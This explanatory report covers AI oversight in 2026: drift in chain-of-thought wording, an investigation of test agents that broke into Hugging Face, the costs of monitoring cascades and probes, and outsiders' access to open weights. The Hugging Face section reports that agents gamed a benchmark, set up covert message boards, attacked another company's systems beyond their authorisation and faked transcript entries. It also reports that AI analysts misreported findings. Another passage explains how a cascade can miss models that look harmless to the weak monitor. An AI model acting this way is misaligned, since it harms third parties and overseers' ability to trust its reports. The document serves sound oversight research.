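Names can also drift from their usual meaning. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, as the tester. OpenAI and Apollo suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because "Redwood" seems to stand for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they examined, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A reader who took the name literally would conclude that the model had a specific but mistaken belief about who was testing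 it.

Readers can still follow much of o3's reasoning. In one excerpt, the model considers whether it can secretly use code against instructions and notes that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The odd use of "vantage" hardly obscures the meaning. But OpenAI says that in several cases where o3 misbehaved, its reason was not directly interpretable from the chain of thought.

### Whether later models are easier to read

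OpenAI's next models seem to have used less of this vocabulary. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible and takes this as a sign of deliberate correction. Andresen also describes Anthropic's and Google's models as reasoning largely in plain English.

Language mixing later increased in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Apollo tested before its release in February 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes in otherwise English sentences, and they were more common when the model had fallen into repetitive loops. The count would miss any switch into French or Spanish, since those use the Latin alphabet.

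GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is odd mainly because it is compressed. In tests that OpenAI published with the model, UK AISI found it more compressed than the reasoning of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute could generally understand it, but found more phrases with no clear meaning. It expected some of these, such as OpenAI's names for its levels of cybersecurity risk, to make sense with the right context. The test covered only single exchanges. UK AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task, where most monitoring of an agent would happen.

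These measurements don't show a single trend. The strangest vocabulary has become less prominent since o3, while foreign words and clipped phrasing have each increased in at least one later model.

### Why the wording drifts

When reinforcement learning scores only the answer, the model isn't rewarded for using words in their standard sense. Andresen compares this with human languages, which also drift, but slowly, because speakers have to keep understanding one another. The Old English word *gesælig*, roughly "blessed", took about a thousand years to become "silly". A chain of thought only has to be understood by the model that writes it, and training changes how that model reads as well as how it writes. With no confused listener to object, if "scoreboard" happens to appear in successful attempts where the model was thinking about its grader, training can strengthen the association between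 the two.

Each token takes time and computing power, so developers have a reason to reward shorter reasoning. A model can drop articles, verbs and explanations before it loses anything it needs, and it seems able to drop a lot. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes research, co-authored by Weiyan Shi, in which removing half of the reasoning barely hurt performance. The text that a model can do without may include what a monitor relies on. Similarly, an engineer's private notes can leave out why a change is needed, because the engineer already knows.

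Multilingual pretraining makes it easy for a model to switch between languages, such as English and Chinese, and use whichever word fits best at each point. Andresen, who grew up near Gibraltar, compares this to the local mixture of Spanish and English, which is easy for its speakers and awkward for everyone else.

Researchers disagree about how strong these pressures are. Some think that o3 shows what reinforcement learning does by default, and that a model with tidy reasoning has probably been trained to produce it. Others point out that many later models are more capable than o3 and reason more clearly, so o3 may be the result of one untidy training process. Developers rarely disclose enough to settle the question, which matters because readable text is more reassuring if it comes naturally than if a developer has trained the model to produce it. R1-Zero gives some support to both sides.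 Its language deteriorated when nothing rewarded readability, but it became a mix of English and Chinese that a bilingual monitor could still read.

### How much monitors lose

None of these findings measures how much misbehaviour a monitor misses because the wording has drifted. Apollo counted scripts, UK AISI judged legibility, and OpenAI and Apollo traced what particular words meant. A monitor could still catch most misbehaviour despite a lot of strange wording, or miss much more of it because it misunderstood a single term.

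OpenAI's monitorability tests on Astra offer indirect evidence about whether terse phrasing makes reasoning harder to monitor. When Astra's and Sol's reasoning was the same length, the gap in monitorability between them largely closed on several tests, so terse phrasing probably reduced monitorability less on those tests than missing text did. But compressed reasoning fits more content into the same number of tokens, which should have given Astra an advantage at equal length. Sol was also the monitor, and a strong model from the same company may be unusually good at reading this style.

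A cheaper monitor might be worse at following reasoning that has drifted away from plain English. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines whether weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. In practice, monitors are usually weaker than the models they monitor.

### Translation, paraphrase and rewards for consistency

Translation helps with foreign languages, but it doesn't reveal private meanings. A translator would turn "watchers" into the ordinary Chinese word for people who watch, and the private meaning would stay hidden. Translation can also introduce mistakes. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* found that models sometimes made errors when they translated a question into English that they probably would have avoided by reasoning in the original language. Translated reasoning given to a monitor could contain similar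 errors, so the monitor should keep the original text beside the translation.

Paraphrasing can disrupt hidden codes in a model's reasoning or make the reasoning easier for a monitor to read. If a second model rewrites each step and the first model has to continue from the rewritten version, any code hidden in the exact wording should stop working. Andresen suggests going further and replacing free prose with a fixed format, with entries such as "PRIMALITY_CHECK(7)". If the second model only rewrites the text for the monitor, it has to guess what phrases like "disclaim illusions" mean. A fluent wrong guess would be worse than the original, because the monitor would no longer see that anything was unclear. Andresen also suggests having a weaker model report which steps it cannot follow, which avoids this problem. Andresen considers none of these methods proven.

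DeepSeek's results directly support only one of these remedies, the consistency reward, and only for preventing mixed languages. The reward counts words in the target language, so an unclear English sentence such as "The scoreboard may vantage this, so disclaim" would still receive the highest score.

The main objection to such rewards is that tidier text may reveal less. Penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought can teach a model to stop writing them down, but a reward based on a word count applies much milder pressure. A confession gets the same reward as an innocent remark if both are in English, so the model has no direct reason to hide anything. Rewarding English could still remove a useful warning sign, since GPT-5.3-Codex switched scripts more often when its reasoning was breaking down.

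The objection is stronger against the rest of R1's training. Human annotators corrected some of the starting examples, and they may have removed content as well as bad grammar. In the final stage, DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward that covered the whole response, so it put pressure on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. R1's reasoning is easy to read, but that is weak evidence that the model writes down its harmful intentions.

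Training a model on examples of written reasoning can also fail to make its own reasoning tidier. Researchers who worked on the o3 transcripts have said that loops of words such as "disclaim" became much more common after safety training, which included such examples. They had not expected the increase.

A developer could test the objection by training two otherwise identical models, one with a consistency reward and one without, and comparing how much known misbehaviour a monitor catches in each. DeepSeek's published comparison covers mathematics and coding, so it shows how much the reward reduces capability but not how it affects monitoring. Developers can also track what suspicious words refer to at successive points in training, as OpenAI and Apollo did. Outsiders mostly can't do this for the leading closed models, because they would need the raw reasoning of unreleased versions.

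## The Hugging Face break-in and the reliance on written records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The inquiry that followed showed that investigators can learn a lot from text and depend heavily on it. A monitor that misses something may get another chance at the model's next action, but an investigator who arrives after an incident has only what the system left behind, which for today's AI agents is almost entirely text.

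### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent proves its success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly alone in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed traces of one another in a shared internal software store, and from 8 July they used it as a message board.

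METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents developed a universal cheat for the benchmark in only four hours. They held back from using it because they thought a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who got the flag the wrong way. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a grader, and the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

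About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own tests four days later. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

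### Reconstructing the incident

Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

The team could use the board to check whether it had enough transcripts. On the second visit, when it had about 285, it took a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could identify who wrote only three of those. Most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. With a new sample of 100, the team traced 93 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author. METR estimates that it then had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

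The chain of thought provided evidence of the agents' motives. One agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which makes it hard to argue that the agent had misread its instructions. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. It found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

There was too much text for three people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One of these AI analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR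 did not notice its AI analysts lying deliberately, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.

The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access either. This was an understandable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody could rerun part of the incident with one detail changed. For instance, nobody could tell an agent that no grader would read its transcript and see whether it still joined in.

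### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that an agent had faked. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show false output, or show one command while the computer ran another. METR says every fake it found was a small, obvious test. Its search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. A more skilful fake would also be harder to find. METR doubts that any agent managed a large deception, because it would expect to have seen partly successful attempts as well.

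OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI and METR may be describing different attempts or different logs. METR's finding matters more for judging the investigation because it concerns the records the investigators used.

The agents do not seem to have manipulated their chains of thought. METR searched for agents planning to do so and found none, even though the grader they imagined could have read the chains of thought too. One explanation METR offers is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the model may have learned not to worry about graders reading them. If that is right, it is a good argument for the policy. But later models may not behave the same way, since GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, has much more control over what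 its reasoning reveals.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The monitor was not running on these tests. OpenAI had used such monitoring mostly on its staff's coding agents and much less on research.

The claim is plausible. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first breach came about two and a half days after the first post on the July message board. The agents also wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI revised and expanded the monitor after the incident, and an incident is easier to recognise once it has happened.

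Alarms also help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI had already received several. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared software store. After finding that the agents had taken control of the store, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, a rule that could be as important as the monitor.

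### What investigators would lose without text

Taylor wrote in May that current AI systems store memories and communicate in text, and that future ones might not.

Today's agents save written notes. An agent with a vector memory would save part of its internal state as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and load them again later. In July, one agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Investigators could follow the handover because both agents wrote about it. If the first agent had passed on vectors without describing them, investigators would have seen what the new agent did next but not what it had learned. They could have tried loading the vectors into the same model and questioning it, but this model was inaccessible.

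Taylor treats vector memory as a future possibility, and much of the recent work on agent memory still produces something a person can read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, describes systems that save reusable routines, general lessons, or notes that a person can inspect. Even these systems build up what the survey calls "audit debt". An agent can apply a lesson from one experiment to another where it does not hold, and no current memory store separates tested lessons from lucky ones, so an investigator can read a note without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

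Agents could also send one another activations instead of words. Investigators would still have records of who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent. In July, those records would have shown a large group of agents and probably its busiest organisers, but not that some agents were pressing others to sacrifice their own tasks for an experiment.

The text on the board was hard to read. The first message, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", came from an agent asking for suggestions on an impossible task. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to leave out necessary context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. The agents still wrote in words, even though they had set up the channel themselves.

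Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it is in use, would leave investigators without a fixed model to examine. More than a thousand of the July agents ran on the same research model, so one saved copy represents all of them. If each agent had updated its own weights as it worked, investigators would have needed a copy of each agent's weights from the moment it acted.

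Companies do not yet run their main models this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that the weights of current language models are largely static because learning new tasks tends to make a model worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The paper warns that if researchers solve this problem, malicious users could feed a model bad data, or the model could accidentally unlearn its safety training.

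The July incident includes a mild example of a habit carried forward in a model's weights. During the research model's training, some agents had used improvised channels to communicate, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI rebuilt the software store in early July, which removed the old message board, but agents created a new one within a day of the restart. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made the idea more obvious to them. It could trace the habit because it had kept transcripts of the training. To trace a habit in a model that learned during use, a company would need similar records of everything the model had learned from.

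### Missing, unread and unreadable records

The files on the message board show several ways a written record can fail. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. Many of the others were corrupted or incomplete. METR ran or inspected only a small part of what it had decoded. It also estimates that 3 to 4% of the agents' activity is missing from the record because their computing environments reset. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending.

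Investigators usually can't recover missing records, so companies have to save records as they are made, somewhere the agents cannot reach. This also protects against faked entries that replace true ones. Taylor recommends keeping logs good enough to both investigate and reproduce worrying behaviour, though reproducing it also requires access to the model.

The research model's activations are a less obvious case. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) observes that neither report describes anyone examining the model's internals, and argues that they seemed unreadable only because nobody had read them. "Missing" is probably more accurate than "unread", since storing everything a model computes isn't feasible. But while the weights stay fixed, a company can largely recreate the activations by running a saved transcript through a saved model. This can work despite the faked entries, because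 the transcript still records what the model read. OpenAI would have to give investigators guarded access to the locked model. If the weights had changed during use, investigators would need the version that was running at the time.

A vector memory could be complete and authentic but still unreadable. Without a way to interpret it, better logging would only preserve more unreadable data, and extra reviewers would not help. Developers can avoid this problem most reliably at the design stage, and Taylor advises them to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible.

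The problem of unread records takes the least new technology to fix. Throughout the attack, OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed what they were doing, but no monitor was reading them. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of AI computing credits in six days investigating this one incident, and still ran out of time to read much of what its AI analysts had written.

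## The cost of having one model check another

Monitors like the one OpenAI was not running during the Hugging Face break-in cost money every time they run. Using a second model to check what the first one wrote and did is therefore practical only while the check stays affordable relative to the work.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a literature review that miclchen wrote with Claude Opus 4.6, summarises the system. The monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, so OpenAI runs one of its strongest models of the time at length on each session. The monitor reads the whole record, including the chain of thought and every tool output, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic goes unmonitored,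 mostly from unusual or local setups.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, and others they might have missed. OpenAI says it can't confidently estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic.

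Two features of this system could make it more expensive. The monitor comes from the same family as the agents, so critics worried that it might hide their misbehavior. OpenAI replied that it checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. Each check adds to the cost. The monitor also reports half an hour after a session, which is too late to stop anything the agent did. OpenAI plans to check some high-risk actions before they happen, which means running the monitor while the agent waits.

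According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), extending monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra in September came "with significant compute cost", though OpenAI gave no figure. Unlike monitoring staff, monitoring customers takes more compute with every sale.

### What a monitor adds to the bill

AI companies usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, which lowers the cost of monitoring because monitors mostly read. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens at an illustrative price of $10 per million, so the session costs $1.00. A monitor reads those tokens at $2 per million, for $0.20, and writes 5,000 tokens of its own at $10 per million, for $0.05. Monitoring therefore adds $0.25, or 25%, to the cost of the session.

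If the company will pay for an overhead of only 5%, it can check one session in five. A monitor with 90% recall then catches 18% of the misbehaviour, because

share caught = share of sessions checked × recall = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The overhead depends heavily on how many tokens the monitor generates. If it reasoned for 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the check would cost $0.70, nearly three-quarters as much as the work itself. Running the monitor at maximum effort, as OpenAI chose to do, is therefore expensive.

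Checking before each action can cost even more. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions, one every 2,000 tokens, and the monitor rereads the session from the start each time. It would read 2.55 million tokens in total, for $5.10. The company can avoid most of this cost by caching, which saves the monitor's processing of the earlier text for reuse. But if the monitor also wrote 5,000 tokens before every verdict, the writing alone would cost $2.50.

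### A strong monitor on some sessions, or a weak one on all

A company with a small budget can also use a cheaper monitor. Suppose a weak monitor costs $0.02 per session and catches 60% of misbehaviour when the company limits its alarms to the number people can review. If the alarms go to the strong monitor instead, a false alarm leads only to a second reading, so the company can make the weak monitor more sensitive. Say it then flags 10% of all sessions, including 85% of those with misbehaviour.

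| Plan | Cost per $1.00 session | Misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor on every session | $0.25 | 90% |
| Strong monitor on one session in five | $0.05 | 18% |
| Weak monitor on every session | $0.02 | 60% |
| Weak monitor on every session, strong monitor on the 10% it flags | $0.045 | about 77% |

The combined plan, called a cascade, costs less than a fifth as much as full coverage by the strong monitor and loses only 13 percentage points. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. In any cascade, the strong monitor never checks what the weak one lets through, so a model that had learned to look harmless to the weak monitor would avoid the strong one too.

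### Published overheads

The best figures on computing overhead come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described the overhead of an early version as moderate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the early version's overhead at 23.7% and the later system's at about 1%. Anthropic has also estimated that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25%.

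Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the compute needed for checking. They first increased it by having one classifier read both sides of the conversation. They then added a cascade, and finally replaced its first stage with a probe that reads activations the main model has already computed.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
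|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate checks on input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cascade's first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If a reading by the second classifier costs 1 unit, the average conversation costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three-quarters of it for the first stage. Using a probe for the first stage cuts that stage's cost to almost nothing. The new system passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average conversation costs about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. This saving is much better established than any improvement in safety. The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts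 is too few to show that it is safer than the cascade before it.

Google DeepMind found something similar when it built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving a request. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. A cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain did slightly better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probes still did little against attackers who kept adapting.

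Probes may make some second readings unnecessary. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) say that using a second model to check every step of an agent's work is often impractical. They built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag no more than 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. The probe slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%, although that figure doesn't account for the extra chip the probe ran on. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because language models produced the labels it learned from and similar labels determined the correct answers in the test.

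Training moves some of the cost up front. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million passages, each labelled by a language model that went through a set of policy questions several times. A company pays for this work once, or once for each new model, and can spread the cost over all its traffic.

The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's coding monitor. A classifier for weapons questions detects subjects that a developer can describe in advance and illustrate with many examples. A monitor for agents has to judge, for example, whether deleting a file was part of the job, which may depend on an instruction given hours earlier. Real examples are also rare, as OpenAI's 1,000 alerts show. A probe could still select sessions for the expensive monitor to read, and the total cost would then depend on how many sessions looked suspicious.

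### Whether running models is getting cheaper

How fast the price of using a model falls depends on what a buyer needs it to do. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI tracked the price of matching particular models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, while the price of matching other scores fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

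Prices for the best models have moved much less consistently. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog post from May, says that Google's prices were tripling each year, that OpenAI's had fallen and then risen, and that Anthropic's had stayed flat or dropped for its most powerful models. These are list prices, and large customers often pay less. Competition has since pushed some prices down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's stock market filing that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

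A rise in the number of tokens per task can cancel out a fall in the price per token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing power when running the model. Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will come from models writing far more reasoning, which makes them more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Astra complicates Ord's forecast because it writes less than its predecessor.

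Computing power became scarce in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic limited use at peak hours, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much computing power. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew 80-fold on an annualised basis, which Amodei blamed for its "difficulties with compute". The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21% in October, according to Scott (2026).

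Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November call with investors, reports that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, a design several years old, at up to twice the original rent. The price users paid per token was still falling. Both can happen if better models and software get more tokens out of each chip.

A shortage of computing can be expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts. According to its filing, such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. The company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace the short-term contracts.

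### Which prices matter for monitoring

If all token prices rise by the same proportion, the overhead of monitoring stays the same, because it is the ratio of the check's cost to the agent's. If the price of every token in the earlier example doubled, the agent's session would cost $2.00 and the check $0.50, which is still 25%. A company whose customers accepted the higher price could afford the same monitoring. Longer tasks also leave the ratio roughly unchanged, as long as the monitor reads each token only once.

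The gap between the agent's price and the monitor's price matters more. As a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, this gap widens only for companies that can keep using a monitor of that level. An old model may always be good enough to spot a command that deletes a customer's files, but subtler problems seem to need newer monitors. In an OpenAI study that used models to look for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, according to miclchen. OpenAI found that o1, then only about a year old, was not capable enough for the work. If monitors have to improve as fast as agents, the big price falls that Epoch AI measured won't make the hardest monitoring much cheaper relative to the work it checks.

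Chip scarcity is the most serious threat of the four trends. A company with spare chips pays little more than the cost of electricity to run a monitor on them. When every chip is busy, running the monitor means turning away customers and losing their revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was about $2.6 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of its $17 billion revenue. A 25% monitoring overhead on $10 billion of computing would cost $2.5 billion, nearly all of that profit.

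Some monitoring can wait until demand for computing is lower. Anthropic already schedules training around peak demand to save money, according to Axios, and a company could similarly review finished sessions overnight, though it would then learn of problems hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute target allows little delay, and a check that has to approve an action before it happens allows none. A computing shortage therefore most affects the kind of monitoring that can prevent harm.

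The computing shortage may well ease as new data centres open, and if demand is lower than expected, companies will have more computing than they can sell. Monitoring budgets are more likely to be cut repeatedly during temporary shortages than to decline steadily. A temporary cut can still be harmful if it coincides with the release of a much more capable model, when demand is high and developers know least about how the model behaves.

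### Audits and searches for rare behaviour

Other safety tools besides monitors also need a lot of computing. In an automated audit, one model holds many conversations with another, adapting its approach to try to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic publishes an open-source tool for this called Petri, and UK AISI has built tests of simulated coding agents on it. OpenAI replays old user conversations, with identifying details removed, through new models to find problems before release. In another test of similar scale, it compared Astra and Sol on more than 54,000 coding tasks.

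Rarer behaviour takes more runs to find. A tester needs about 3 ÷ p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where p is the fraction of runs in which it occurs. If each run costs $1.00 for the agent and $0.25 for the monitor, finding behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs and costs $37,500. For behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the cost is $3.75 million. If prices rose fivefold, a budget of $37,500 would cover only 6,000 runs, enough to reliably find behaviour that occurs at least once in 2,000 runs.

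Better search methods can make up for some of this. Alfano and colleagues tested an automated attacker that can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach. It got Beam to carry out half of a set of 100 harmful tasks with a budget of 30 queries per task, while an older method called PAIR needed 131. A fourfold rise in prices would roughly cancel that gain. The attacker also had a defined target for each task. A search for something a model does rarely and unprompted has much less to guide it, and may have to rely on a very large number of attempts.

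A developer pays for an audit once per model, no matter how many customers use the model, so large companies will probably keep doing audits. Cost is a bigger problem for outsiders with fixed budgets. METR's team used about $400,000 of computing credits to study a single incident.

### Fewer checks, or weaker ones

More expensive inference would reduce how much checking companies do, but probably wouldn't end it. How much that matters depends on what a company wants from the checking. In the example with a 5% budget, the monitor catches 18% of bad sessions. If an agent has a bad habit that shows up in 20 sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98%, and the company could then try to train the habit away. But if the agent does one disastrous thing in one session, the company has an 82% chance of missing it.

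A company under pressure could check fewer sessions or use less computing for each check. If it publishes its coverage, outsiders can understand a fall from 99.9% to 20%. But if it switches to a smaller monitor or lowers the monitor's reasoning effort, coverage stays at 99.9%. The monitor may then raise fewer alarms, which would also happen if the agents were behaving better. Without a good estimate of what the monitor misses in real traffic, even the company might not know how much protection it had given up. It could find out by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the traffic and counting how many each monitor catches, but those tests also require computing.

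## Open weights and outsiders' access to models

A company that monitors its own models decides how much to check and how much to tell anyone else. Outsiders can test its claims or do their own safety research only on models they can access. Open-weight models are the most accessible, because anyone can download, run and inspect their trained parameters. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive a reply.

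Much outside research relies on companies continuing to release open-weight models that are not far behind the best closed ones. Companies release these models for their own reasons and could stop. The releases also weaken some of the protections on closed models, so they have drawbacks for safety as well as benefits.

### Research that needs the weights

Anyone with an account can test whether a closed model flatters its users or follows a planted hint. Studying how the model produces its answers usually requires more access, because a public API doesn't return the model's activations.

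Google DeepMind has made this kind of study easier for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a set of ready-made tools, most of them sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many features that a researcher can try to label. The tools cover every layer of ten models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a pretrained version and a version trained further for chat, so a researcher can compare the two to see what the later training changed. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation suggests using the tools to investigate hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

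The tools would be of little use to outsiders who lacked the weights they were built for. Google DeepMind has also made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, though it hopes others will find these ones useful. In this case, outside researchers rely on a company's willingness to publish both a model and expensive tools for studying it.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also build deliberately flawed test models. To test whether an audit can find a hidden goal, a researcher can train one into an open model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the goal is. An ordinary model is unsuitable for this test because, if the auditors find nothing, the model may simply not have a hidden goal. Some companies let customers pay for further training of closed models, but the companies control the training methods and can refuse data meant to make a model misbehave.

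Open weights also make replication easier, because a downloaded file stays the same while companies update and withdraw their closed models. The claim that DeepSeek R1's reasoning was often illegible failed to replicate when someone reran the code with a different company hosting the same weights. That check was possible because R1's weights are open, so more than one company could host them.

### Automated researchers and small open models

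Retraining experiments repeatedly change a model's weights to find what fixes a problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes giving this job to AI agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo families.

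Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and repeated the process, producing 1,601 methods in all.

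The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100% (0.30 ÷ 0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If it makes no progress on the second benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

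The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. They also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures the humans had tackled. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

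The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost ability, because it used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

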